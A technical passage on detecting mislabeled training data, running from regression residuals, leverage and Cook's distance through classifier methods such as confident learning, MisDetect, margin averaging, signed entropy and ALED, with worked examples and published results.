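The second equation gives s₍ᵢ₎, the residual standard deviation without example i, and again requires no refitting. Because s₍ᵢ₎² cannot be negative, the equation implies that the simpler version, which uses s, can never exceed √(n − p), however wrong the label is. Cook calls the version with s the "studentized residual", while Hoaglin and Welsch use that name for the version with s₍ᵢ₎. In R, `rstandard` computes the version with s and `rstudent` computes the version with s₍ᵢ₎.

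If the model is right and the noise is normally distributed, the externally studentized residual follows a t distribution with n − p − 1 degrees of freedom. An analyst can use this distribution to calculate how often a correct label would produce a residual at least as large as the one observed. Among 10,000 correct labels, about 500 will fall outside a 95% range by chance, so the Carnegie Mellon notes recommend dividing the chosen error rate by the number of examples tested.

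Studentizing puts all residuals on the same scale, but label errors are still harder to detect at high leverage. An error of size D at a point with leverage h adds (1 − h)D to a residual whose standard deviation is σ√(1 − h), so it shifts the residual by √(1 − h) × D/σ standard deviations. If D is 10 and σ is 2, the shift is 4.5 standard deviations at a leverage of 0.2 but only 1.4 at a leverage of 0.92, and the residual of a correct label is often that large by chance.

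### Cook's distance

None of these residuals measures how much an example affects the fitted model. High leverage does not guarantee a large effect either, because a high-leverage example's label may agree with the others. The Carnegie Mellon notes show this with a made-up set of points whose fitted slope is 1.96. Adding a point far from the others, but in line with them, changes the slope only to 2.00. Adding a point with ordinary x and y values that does not fit the pattern changes it to 1.69.

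Cook's distance measures how far all the predictions move when one example is deleted. By the argument for the held-out residual, deleting example i has the same effect on the line as changing its label by e/(1 − h), to the value that the other examples predict. The prediction for each example j then moves by hⱼᵢe/(1 − h). The squares of the entries hⱼᵢ add up to h, so the squared movements add up to he²/(1 − h)². Dividing by p and the residual variance makes the result comparable across datasets:

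Cook's distance = e²h/(p s²(1 − h)²)

This is also the square of the simpler studentized residual, times h/(1 − h), divided by p. One factor reflects how badly the label fits and the other how much pull the input gives it, so very different examples can get the same score. Cook constructed four such examples, here restated in terms of leverage:

| Studentized residual (with s) | Leverage | p × Cook's distance |
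|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 1.73 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 3.00 | 0.50 | 9 |
| 5.20 | 0.25 | 9 |

Cook considered the labels in the last two rows extreme enough to reject as outliers, but not those in the first two. The first two rows score just as high, mainly because of their inputs.

Cook judged the size of the distance by comparing it with confidence regions, the sets of parameter values compatible with the data at a given confidence level. If the distance equals the median of an F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom, deleting the example moves the estimated parameters to the edge of their 50% confidence region. Cook wanted the estimate to stay well within the 10% region whichever example was deleted, but this was a guideline for judging size and not a test of whether a label is wrong.

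| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | e | The gap between the label and a prediction that the label helped to determine |
| Leverage | h | How far the prediction moves when its own label changes by 1 |
| Held-out residual | e/(1 − h) | The gap between the label and what the other examples predict |
| Externally studentized residual | e/(s₍ᵢ₎√(1 − h)) | How large that gap is compared with ordinary noise |
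| Cook's distance | e²h/(p s²(1 − h)²) | How far all the predictions move without the example |

### Five points and one wrong label

Take five examples with inputs x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, whose true labels are y = x. The model is a straight line with an intercept, so p = 2. The average input is 4, and the squared deviations from it sum to S = 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 36 = 50. The leverages are therefore 0.38, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.92, which add up to p. Only the last exceeds 0.8, which is twice the average leverage.

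In case A, the label at x = 10 is recorded as 0 when it should be 10. The fitted line is y = 2.8 − 0.2x, which slopes the wrong way. The last column of the table shows e²h, a first-order estimate of self-influence, the score researchers often use for larger models.

| x | Recorded y | Residual | Held-out residual | Externally studentized | Cook's distance | e²h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.6 | −2.6 | −1.5 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
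| 2 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0 (wrong) | −0.8 | −10.0 | unbounded | 17.25 | 0.59 |

The label error is −10, but only 8% of it, −0.8, remains in the residual. Two correct labels have residuals larger in magnitude, and the one at x = 4 is more than twice as large. The held-out residual recovers the full −10. Cook's distance is also largest for the wrong label, and deleting this example would move the parameters to the edge of their 98% confidence region. The wrong label ranks only third by the score e²h, because that score lacks the division by (1 − h)², which at this leverage multiplies Cook's distance by about 156.

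The externally studentized residual is unbounded because the other four points lie exactly on a line, so the noise estimate without the wrong label is zero. If the first four labels are slightly noisy (1.1, 1.9, 3.1 and 3.9), the residual is about −22. A correct label would have a residual at least this large in magnitude about once in 500 times, or about once in 100 after allowing for five tests.

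In case B, the label at x = 10 is correct, but the label at x = 4 is recorded as −6 instead of 4, again an error of −10.

| x | Recorded y | Residual | Held-out residual | Externally studentized | Cook's distance | e²h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −6 (wrong) | −8.0 | −10.0 | unbounded | 0.38 | 12.80 |
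| 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 1.8 | 10.78 | 3.68 |

This time the wrong label is obvious from its residual, and e²h ranks it first. But the correct label at x = 10 has a Cook's distance almost 30 times as high and the largest held-out residual.

The correct example at x = 10 scores high because it keeps the wrong label at x = 4 from tilting the fitted line. With all the examples included, x = 4 is the average input, so the wrong label lowers the line from y = x to y = x − 2 without changing its slope. Without the example at x = 10, the wrong label is at the end of the remaining data and tilts the line to y = 5 − 2x. That line predicts −15 at x = 10, where the recorded label is 10, so the held-out residual is 25.

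The example with the suspicious label is therefore not always the most influential one. It is in case A, but in case B, deleting the example with the highest Cook's distance would remove a correct label and reverse the slope of the line. Deleting the suspicious example instead would restore y = x exactly.

Of the scores in the two tables, only the externally studentized residual ranks the wrong label first in both cases. It succeeds at x = 10 in case B because it accounts for the greater uncertainty of a prediction so far from the other inputs. The test is easy, though, because it has a single error and almost no noise, and several errors can mask one another. The test also assumes that a straight line is the right model. If the true relationship bent downward after x = 4, the label of 0 in case A could be correct, and we couldn't tell from these five points.

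When a dataset contains one error and the other labels lie exactly on a line, Cook's distance at the wrong label is (n − p)/p × h/(1 − h), which does not depend on the size of the error. In the example above, an error of −1 at x = 10 would also score 17.25, because s² shrinks in proportion to the squared residual. Cook's distance measures an example's effect relative to the noise in the data, so a high value does not by itself mean that predictions would change enough to matter.

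The score e²h has a different weakness. At a wrong label whose neighbors are all correct and free of noise, it equals h(1 − h)²D². For a given error, this is largest at a leverage of one third and falls toward zero as leverage approaches 0 or 1. An error at very low leverage scores low because it hardly changes its own prediction, and an error at very high leverage scores low because it pulls the prediction close to the wrong label, which leaves a small residual.

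### The same quantities on real data

Hoaglin and Welsch applied these measures to the ten beams. Three beams stood out, and their figures also give Cook's distance:

| Beam | Leverage | Residual | Externally studentized | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.44 | −3.3 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.17 | −1.0 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 0.18 |

Beams 1 and 6 have residuals of almost the same size, but beam 1's higher leverage makes its residual harder to explain as noise. Beam 4 fits fairly well, but removing it changes each parameter by roughly 1 to 1.5 standard errors, as does removing beam 1. Removing beam 6 has about a quarter of that effect. Nobody remeasured the beams for this analysis, so it cannot show whether any recorded strength is wrong.

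Cook's example uses US economic data from 1947 to 1962 to predict total employment from six other variables. The year 1956 has the largest studentized residual, but its Cook's distance is only 0.23. The highest distance, 0.61, is for 1951, which has neither the largest studentized residual nor the highest leverage. Cook points out that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. If the war explains the high distance, the employment figure is correct and describes an unusual year.

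The measures tend to agree more on larger datasets with few features, where most leverages are tiny because they still add up to p. The Carnegie Mellon notes fit a straight line to several hundred American communities, predicting economic mobility from the share of workers with a short commute. Correcting the residuals for leverage made no visible difference to the plots. Eight of the ten communities with the largest externally studentized residuals are also among the ten with the highest Cook's distances. The other two with the highest Cook's distances are Kotzebue and Bethel in Alaska, where 86% and 91% of workers have short commutes. Rare features can still produce high leverage in a large dataset, as in the case of the lone Finnish email.

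Because a single number may not show why an example scored high, Cook recommended that regression programs print the studentized residual, the variance ratio h/(1 − h) and the distance side by side. Hoaglin and Welsch also preferred to examine leverage and studentized residuals separately. They treated both as clues for further investigation and warned against discarding examples automatically, because an example with an unusual input often provides the most information about the slope. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, deletion is best justified when there is good reason to think a value is wrong and no way to correct it, as when a medical record lists a patient's temperature as 200 degrees.

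## Residuals in classifiers, and what happens when the model fits every label

A linear regression has one residual per example because it predicts one number. A classifier predicts a probability for every class, so its residual for each example has one entry per class. Each entry is the label value, which is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others, minus the predicted probability. Suppose a mail program sorts messages into spam, newsletters and personal mail, and gives one message probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the recorded label is "newsletter", the residual is (0 − 0.7, 1 − 0.2, 0 − 0.1) = (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1).

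The residual's entry for the recorded class is 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded label. Cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to any number of classes, is −ln p. Both grow as p falls, so they rank examples in the same order, but their scales differ. When p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the residual only rises from 0.9 to 0.999, while the loss triples from 2.3 to 6.9. An average loss over several predictions therefore depends heavily on the few that give the recorded label the lowest probability.

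The residual also determines how training changes the model. A neural network computes a score for each class, called a *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by their sum. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the label, which is the residual with its sign reversed. A training step on the message above pushes the "newsletter" logit up and the "spam" logit down by nearly as much.

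### Why a large residual is evidence of a wrong label

Take two classes, and suppose that labels flip with probability r in either direction. Let q be the clean probability of the recorded label, meaning the share of examples with the same features that truly belong to the recorded class. A correct record requires that the true class is the recorded one and the label survived, which has probability (1 − r)q. A wrong record requires that the true class is the other one and the label flipped, which has probability r(1 − q). The chance that a recorded label is wrong is therefore

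r(1 − q) / ((1 − r)q + r(1 − q))

| Clean probability of the recorded label, q | Chance it is wrong if r = 1% | If r = 10% | If r = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 50% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

A label is more likely wrong than right only when q is below r. In a carefully labeled dataset, even a label with a clean probability of 1% may be at least as likely to be right as wrong, because unusual examples are then about as common as errors. At q = 0.5 the features do not help, and the chance of an error is the noise rate.

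A model trained on noisy labels learns the noisy probability, r + (1 − 2r)q, instead of q. With r = 10% and q = 0.01, a model that has learned the pattern perfectly gives the recorded label a probability of 0.108. Treating this prediction as q gives a 48% chance that the label is wrong, but the actual chance is 92%. The noise doesn't change the ranking of examples, but a cutoff on the predicted probability has to account for it.

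A real model's residual is useful evidence of mislabeling only if the other data predict the true class confidently and the model has not fitted the wrong label.

Ambiguous examples and repeated errors both fail to meet the condition about the other data. If users report 60% of an airline's legitimate offers as spam, a filter that has learned from those reports gives each offer a 0.6 probability of being spam. The wrong labels then have a residual of 0.4 and the correct ones 0.6, so a ranking by residual puts the correct labels first.

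### When the network fits every label

Ordinary training can violate the condition about fitting. Once a network has memorized its training labels, as in Baygorrea and Gomes's experiment, almost every residual is close to zero, whether the label is right or wrong. In linear regression, a point with a leverage of 1 also has a zero residual whatever its label, but memorization affects nearly the whole training set.

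Minimizing the loss pushes the model toward fitting every label. In the earlier group of 100 legitimate emails with 20 wrong labels, the filter can get its average loss below 0.50 only by memorizing individual labels.

Harutyunyan (2023), in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, discusses a general version of this argument, which Achille and Soatto published in 2018. They split the expected training loss into three parts:

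expected loss = uncertainty of the labels given the inputs + error in the learned probabilities − information about the labels stored in the weights

The last part counts only information that the inputs do not already provide. It has a minus sign, so storing the labels reduces the loss. Harutyunyan also proves that if the labels are noisy and the weights hold little of this information, the model must get a minimum number of training labels wrong. Common ways to restrain a network do not guarantee that the weights hold little of it. In Harutyunyan's tests on handwritten digits with 80% label noise, networks still memorized labels when trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, or weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

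### Held-out predictions

One remedy is to predict each label with a model that was not trained on that example. In k-fold cross-validation, a developer divides the dataset into k parts, or folds, trains a model on all but one of them, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining fold. Repeating this for each fold gives every example a held-out prediction. With 10,000 emails and four folds, each model trains on 7,500 emails and predicts the labels of the other 2,500. Neural networks have no exact shortcut like the one for linear regression, so they need k training runs.

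Holding out an example prevents the model from memorizing that example's label, but not its neighbors' labels. If 20% of the labels in a large group of similar legitimate emails are flipped at random, a nearest-neighbor classifier's held-out predictions will differ from 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the correct ones. Flagging every label that differs from its prediction would then flag wrong labels on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the emails and correct labels on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, so half of the flagged labels would be correct. A model that predicts a 0.2 chance of spam for every email in the group would flag only the wrong labels. Cross-validation therefore works best with models that have not memorized their training labels, for example because training stopped early.

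Label errors can also go undetected when two near-copies of an image have the same wrong label and fall into different folds, because a model trained on one can predict that wrong label for the other.

### Confident learning and its class thresholds

The simplest use of held-out predictions is to flag every example whose most probable class differs from its label. This works badly when the model is more confident about some classes than others, as often happens when classes differ in size. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, therefore set a separate threshold for each class. Their method, which the software package cleanlab implements, has four main steps:

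1. Compute held-out probabilities for every example. Their experiments used four folds.
2. For each class j, average the predicted probability of j over the examples labeled j. This average is the threshold tⱼ.
3. For each example, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, keep the most probable one. If there are none, leave the example uncounted.
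4. Flag the example if the class from step 3 differs from the recorded label.

Suppose the average predicted probability of spam is 0.6 among emails labeled spam, and the average predicted probability of legitimate is 0.9 among emails labeled legitimate. The simple rule would flag both an email labeled legitimate with a predicted spam probability of 0.65 and an email labeled spam with a predicted legitimate probability of 0.65. Using the averages as thresholds flags only the first, because 0.65 is above the spam threshold of 0.6 but below the legitimate threshold of 0.9.

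The method also counts how many examples with each recorded label seem to belong to each of the other classes. It rescales these counts to match the number of examples with each label, then uses them to estimate the number of errors for every pair of classes. A variant uses these estimates to decide how many examples to remove from each class, starting with those whose recorded label has the lowest predicted probability.

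Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method can find all the wrong labels and no correct ones. The chance of a label being flipped must depend only on the true class, and each recorded label must be more likely for examples of its own class than for examples of any other. The predicted probabilities can be wrong, as long as the errors don't move any of them across its threshold. For example, if a dog is mislabeled as a fox, the threshold for "dog" is 0.8 and the ideal prediction is 0.9, the prediction can be 0.1 too low and the method will still find the error.

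The theorem assumes ideal predictions, which depend only on an example's true class, so every photograph of a dog gets the same probabilities. It therefore does not cover a photograph of a dog that looks half like a fox, and human labeling errors tend to occur on examples like that.

On ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labeled "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so this reflects overlapping classes more than careless labeling. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the method with human judgments on CIFAR-10, and its experiments suggest that the errors the method flagged did not match those that people recognized.

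In *MisDetect*, Deng, Chai and colleagues (2024) object that confident learning trains its models on wrong labels along with correct ones, so the models may overfit the errors before anyone uses their predictions. They instead look for errors during training.

### Early loss

Losses recorded during training can help identify wrong labels that the network later memorizes, because networks usually fit shared patterns before individual errors. In the group of 100 emails, every label has a loss of 0.69 when the filter predicts 0.5. When the prediction falls to 0.2, the correct labels have a loss of 0.22 and the wrong ones a loss of 1.61. This gap closes if the network goes on to memorize the wrong labels.

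MisDetect trains for three epochs at a time and computes the loss, −ln p, of each example. Examples with a loss more than one standard deviation above the average become suspects, and those more than one standard deviation below it join a pool of presumably clean examples. Difficult examples with correct labels can also have a high early loss, so the method trains a model on the clean pool and estimates how far each suspect would move that model's parameters. It removes the suspects with the largest estimated effect, then trains for another three epochs.

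To decide when to stop, Deng and colleagues divide each example's loss by the total loss and compute the entropy of the resulting shares sᵢ, −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ. Entropy falls as a few examples come to account for most of the loss. In the email group, it is 4.61 when all losses are equal and 4.14 when the prediction reaches 0.2. It rises again once the network starts fitting the wrong labels, and the method stops after three consecutive epochs of rising entropy. A second classifier, trained on the examples already sorted, then classifies the rest using their features, losses and nearest neighbors.

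Deng and colleagues tested the method on 15 image and tabular datasets, planting errors in 12 of them. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

MisDetect's F1 score was 14% higher than cleanlab's on average. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels wrong, MisDetect scored 0.86 and cleanlab 0.74. Early loss alone does not explain this advantage, because a version that used early loss once, without repeated removal, scored 0.62 on CIFAR-10. That version also did worse than cleanlab on five of the eight datasets with exact scores in the paper.

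The method also needs a rough estimate of the noise rate in advance, to set how many examples to remove in each round. Deng and colleagues suggest getting this estimate by having experts check a small sample.

### Average margin

A single early snapshot can catch an example at an unlucky moment. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, average over many epochs instead. Their *margin* at epoch t is the logit of the recorded class minus the largest other logit:

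Mₜ = z(recorded class) − max z(other classes)

The margin is negative when the network ranks another class above the assigned label. The area under the margin (AUM) is the average of Mₜ, the margin at epoch t, over the epochs, and a low value suggests a wrong label. In one example from CIFAR-10, the margins of a correctly labeled image and a mislabeled one crossed several times during training, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs.

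The usual range of the score differs between datasets, so Pleiss and colleagues set the cutoff using examples they have deliberately mislabeled. With N examples in c classes, they move N/(c + 1) random examples to an invented extra class. They train until the step size first drops, roughly halfway through a normal run, because networks tend to memorize more after that point. They then flag every example outside the extra class whose score is at or below the 99th percentile of the scores inside it. They repeat the process with different examples in the extra class to check those that the first run could not. The two half-length runs take about as much computation as training one network normally.

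With uniform label flips on three image datasets, the method's precision and recall were at least 90% at high noise rates. The method also helped on some data without planted errors. Removing the flagged 13% of CIFAR-100 cut the test error from 33.0% to 31.8%, and removing the flagged 17.8% of a dataset of web images cut the test error from 21.4% to 19.8%. On ImageNet, the method flagged under 3% of the images, and removing them did not reduce the error.

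The cutoff fails when many errors follow the same pattern. Suppose there are ten classes, 40% of labels are wrong, and the network has learned the noisy probabilities without memorizing anything. A difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margins follow directly:

| Type of label | Margin with uniform flips | Margin if all errors in a class go to one other class |
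|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Wrong | −2.6 | −0.4 |
| Invented class | −1.8 | −1.8 |

Under uniform flips, the wrong labels fall below the invented class and the method catches them. When all mislabeled birds carry the label "dog", the network gives "dog" a fairly high score for every bird, so the wrong labels stay above the cutoff. Pleiss and colleagues found low recall in this setting. After they removed the flagged images, test error on CIFAR-10 was 41.3%, compared with 12.5% under uniform flips at the same rate. The calculation also predicts failure under milder noise, when 20% of labels flip to one other class, but the method worked well there.

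### Signed entropy integral

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, start from the observation that the network tends to stay uncertain about mislabeled images. They measure its uncertainty at each epoch by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. Some correct but difficult images have equally high entropy, so they add a sign:

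signed entropy = H if the most probable class is the recorded label, and −H if it is not

The *signed entropy integral* (SEI) is the sum of these values over all epochs. A mislabeled image builds up a large negative total if the network keeps predicting a class other than its label. A difficult but correctly labeled image may start with negative values, but later positive ones offset them. The cutoff is the average score of an invented class, much as in the margin method.

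With two classes, a prediction that contradicts the label changes the score less when the network is more confident. A contradiction with 51% confidence adds −0.69, but one with 99% confidence adds only −0.06. By the formula for a wrong label, the confident contradiction is much stronger evidence. SEI therefore depends on the network remaining unsure about wrong labels, and it could rank an obvious error below a doubtful one.

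SEI nevertheless did well in the published tests. Li and colleagues planted label errors in three medical image datasets, using both uniform flips and flips that imitated a classifier's confusions. SEI had the highest F1 score of 11 methods at every noise rate from 10% to 50%. It also came first, at 84%, on chest X-rays whose original labels came from written reports and whose reference labels were the majority vote of five radiologists.

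F1 scores at different noise rates are not directly comparable. With imitated confusions on skin images, SEI's score rose from 48% at 10% noise to 80% at 50% noise, but flagging every image would have scored 18% and 67% at those same rates.

### Less data or a choice of epochs

Cross-validation leaves less data for training each model and takes more computing time. With four folds, each model trains on 75% of the examples, so a class with eight examples has about six left for training. Ten folds leave 90% of the data but require ten training runs. Losing examples matters most for rare classes, where the model's predictions may already be too uncertain to reveal a wrong label.

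Recording training takes comparatively little time. SEI stores one running total per example. On PANDA, a dataset of prostate tissue images, it made each epoch about 6.5% slower. A full run took 5.7 hours, about the same as the margin method, while a method based on repeated cross-validation took 7.4 hours.

The difficulty is choosing the epochs. Pleiss and colleagues stop early to avoid memorization, but Li and colleagues recommend using the whole run. Their results on PANDA, with half the labels wrong, show how much the choice matters:

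| Epochs included in the signed entropy score | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 75% |
| 21–70 | 51% |
| 101–150 | 57% |
| Last epoch only | 57% |
| All 150 | 82% |

On their own, the later epochs scored below the 67% that flagging every image would score here. Most of the evidence seems to come from the first 20 epochs, although adding the later ones improved the result. Part of the difference may also come from the cutoff, which affects F1 as much as the ranking does. The length of the run mattered little when the score included every epoch. Runs of 100, 150 and 200 epochs all scored between 81% and 82%.

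Pickler and colleagues compared scores from held-out predictions with scores from ordinary training and found that holding examples out did not consistently improve detection. For most methods other than confident learning, they prefer scores recorded during ordinary training, but this requires a model that learns in gradual steps. Deng and colleagues note that early loss does not work for random forests, which combine many decision trees and do not train by gradient descent. Confident learning works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, including random forests.

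## Whether mislabeled examples occupy unusual places in feature space

Changing a label does not change the input. If labels flip at random, the mislabeled examples are a random sample of the dataset, so their inputs are no more unusual than the rest. A leverage score computed from the inputs alone, as in linear regression, therefore identifies mislabeled examples no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.5.

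The five points from the regression example show this. Their leverages are 0.92, 0.38, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, whichever label is wrong. If the point with the highest leverage is mislabeled, a ranking by leverage has an AUROC of 1. For the other points, in descending order of leverage, the AUROC is 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The average over all five is 0.5.

When labels are flipped more often in one class than another, leverage can help identify mislabeled examples, because the class with more errors may also have more unusual inputs. If that class has more ordinary inputs instead, ranking examples by leverage gives an AUROC below 0.5.

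Some researchers nevertheless expect mislabeled examples to have high leverage. *Influence Sketching* (Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues, 2016) suggests that the labeling process may fail more often on unusual inputs. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) argues more generally that mislabeled examples, by definition, lie in regions of feature space with few other examples.

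Mislabeled examples need not occupy unusual places in the space of inputs, because randomly flipped labels are no more likely to fall on unusual inputs than on typical ones. But mislabeled examples can stand out if people make more mistakes on unusual inputs, if the score compares each example with others that have the same recorded label, if the network's learned features shift to fit the wrong label, or if the score itself includes the label.

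### Human errors on unusual or ambiguous inputs

CIFAR-10N and its companion CIFAR-100N provide the best evidence on where human errors fall, because the original labels serve as a reference. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labeled each image, first choosing one of 20 broad categories and then one of 100 exact classes. Wei and colleagues report these noise rates:

| Label set | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
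| CIFAR-10N, majority vote of three workers | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17.2% to 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N, broad category | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100N, exact class | 40.2% |

In CIFAR-10N, errors tend to fall on the same images. If every image had the same risk of error and the workers erred independently, about 44% of the images would have at least one wrong label. The actual share is 40%. On about 240 images, all three workers chose the same wrong class. Differences between classes explain part of this clustering, but the cluster test described earlier found that error rates also vary within a class.

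Human errors also lower test accuracy more than artificial errors with the same class-by-class rates. Ordinary training on the majority-vote labels reached 87.8% test accuracy, compared with 92.1% on the artificial version. With the 40% noise set, the figures were 77.7% and 86.7%. The gap was only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100N. Wei and colleagues found that networks came to assign high confidence to wrong labels more easily when the errors were human, which they attribute to people mislabeling misleading or ambiguous images.

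This evidence shows that human errors concentrate on certain kinds of image, but not that those images have high leverage. An ambiguous image often lies between two classes, which can put it near the middle of the data, where leverage is lowest. In CIFAR-100N, for example, workers confused snakes and worms about 20% of the time. A blurry picture that could show either animal may be closer to the overall average than a clear picture of a snake. Leverage helps only when people mislabel inputs far from the rest, such as photographs taken from strange angles. Wei and colleagues did not measure how far the mislabeled images were from the center of the data, so their results do not show which case is more common.

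### Distance from the recorded class

A typical image of a dog labeled "cat" is ordinary for the dataset but unusual for the "cat" class. A class-relative method measures how unusual an example is for its recorded class, so it can detect randomly flipped labels.

Suppose a dataset has 100 cats and 100 dogs, described by a single feature. The cats average −2 and the dogs average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The next table compares leverage in a straight-line fit with an intercept against two class-relative measures. The *likelihood ratio* is the feature value's probability density under the other class divided by its density under the recorded class, assuming each class follows a normal distribution.

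| Example | Feature | Leverage | Standard deviations from recorded class | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog labeled "dog" | 2 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Typical dog labeled "cat" | 2 | 0.009 | 4 | 3,000 |
| Unusual dog labeled "dog" | 5 | 0.030 | 3 | below 0.00000001 |
| Ambiguous animal labeled "cat" | 0 | 0.005 | 2 | 1 |

Leverage gives the typical dog the same score under either label and ranks the unusual but correctly labeled dog first. Distance from the recorded class is high for the mislabeled dog, but also for the unusual one. The likelihood ratio separates the mislabeled dog from the unusual one, because the unusual dog's feature value is still more likely for a dog than for a cat. For the ambiguous animal, the ratio is 1, so the feature favors neither label.

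**Neighbor disagreement** is a simpler class-relative measure, which needs no assumption about the shape of each class. It is the share of an example's K nearest neighbors that have a different recorded label:

disagreement = 1 − (number of neighbors with the same label)/K

A rule Wilson proposed in 1972 flags an example when most of its neighbors have a different label. Using several neighbors makes the check much more reliable than using one. In the earlier group of similar legitimate emails with 20% of labels flipped at random, half of the labels flagged by comparison with a single neighbor are wrong. A majority vote of five neighbors flags 94% of the wrong labels and 6% of the correct ones, so 80% of the labels it flags are wrong.

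More neighbors reduce the effect of chance, but they may come from outside the example's own group. If a rare kind of email has only three examples, other kinds will outnumber it in a vote among 50 neighbors. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) therefore sets K, the number of neighbors, to the square root of the number of examples in the recorded class, which gives 10 neighbors for a class of 100 and 100 for a class of 10,000.

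Near a boundary between classes, even correctly labeled examples have many neighbors from the other class. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen et al., 2026) adds a second check for these cases. It trains a model on the examples that seem clean and accepts a suspicious label if the model predicts the same one. Neither check helps when similar examples all have the same wrong label.

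Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, use the likelihood ratio on features that a neural network has learned. The method, ALED for short, handles two classes at a time:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels and record the features that its last hidden layer computes for each image.
2. Reduce these features to a few numbers. One measures the image's position along the line between the two class averages, and the others are random combinations of the features.
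3. Fit a Gaussian, or multidimensional normal distribution, to each recorded class. The fit uses the most compact subset of each class, so that a minority of mislabeled images has little effect on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ten sets of random combinations and average the likelihoods.
5. Flag an image if its features are more than twice as likely under the other class as under the recorded one.

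Chaudhry and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random in four medical image datasets and compared ALED with confident learning. The table shows averages over three runs with DenseNet121, a network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Confident learning: recall | Confident learning: precision | ALED: recall | ALED: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 42% | 94% | 85% | 84% |
| Breast ultrasound | 0% | 0% | 7% | 29% |
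| Retina photographs | 14% | 26% | 47% | 32% |
| Blood cells | 29% | 100% | 91% | 96% |

The labels were flipped at random, so the mislabeled images were no more unusual than the others. They could be identified by their position relative to the recorded class.

Much of ALED's advantage comes from its cutoff. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures the ranking without a fixed cutoff, was often similar for ALED and confident learning, so a looser cutoff would have let confident learning find more errors. ALED also depends on good features. When DenseNet121 started from random weights, ALED still found 90% of the errors in the chest X-rays, but its precision fell to 57%, compared with 96% for confident learning.

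In a separate test with 10% of the chest X-ray labels flipped, Chaudhry and colleagues removed the images each method flagged and trained again. Test error fell by 33.8% with ALED and by 6.2% with confident learning. Confident learning applied to the network's features rather than its predictions reduced the error by 13.5%.

Class-relative methods are harder to evaluate on real errors. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) uses 870,514 apps labeled "removed" or "stable" according to whether they disappeared from the store between two dates. The model is meant to predict which apps violate store policy, but a developer may withdraw a harmless app, and a spam app may go unnoticed.

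The researchers combined three detectors to find apps that were unusual among those with the same label, apps whose labels disagreed with their neighbors' labels, and apps whose labels contradicted a classifier's prediction. All three flagged the same 7,598 apps. Nobody knows why each app disappeared, so the researchers checked the flags against apps whose labels two malware scanners supported. Among the removals with the strongest support, flagged apps were only 0.43 times as common as expected, which suggests that the detectors picked out doubtful "removed" labels. After allowing for the apps' ages, the researchers found no similar evidence for "stable" labels.

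Deleting the flagged apps did not improve the model's test results. But the test labels also record whether an app disappeared, so a model that predicted policy violations better would not necessarily score higher.

A model trained only on flagged apps had an AUROC of 0.25 on the test set, so it learned the usual pattern backwards. This adds little evidence of mislabeling, because two of the detectors select apps whose labels contradict the usual pattern, whether or not those labels are wrong.

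### Learned features that shift toward the wrong label

A wrong label does not change an example's input, but training on it can change the features a neural network computes from that input. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, measured this in ResNet-18, an image network with four main stages of layers. They flipped 50% of the CIFAR-10 labels uniformly and calculated the average features of each class. At the first stage, 29.0% of the mislabeled images were closer to the average of their recorded class than to the average of their true class. The share rose to 99.7% at the last stage. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 28.3% to 98.9%.

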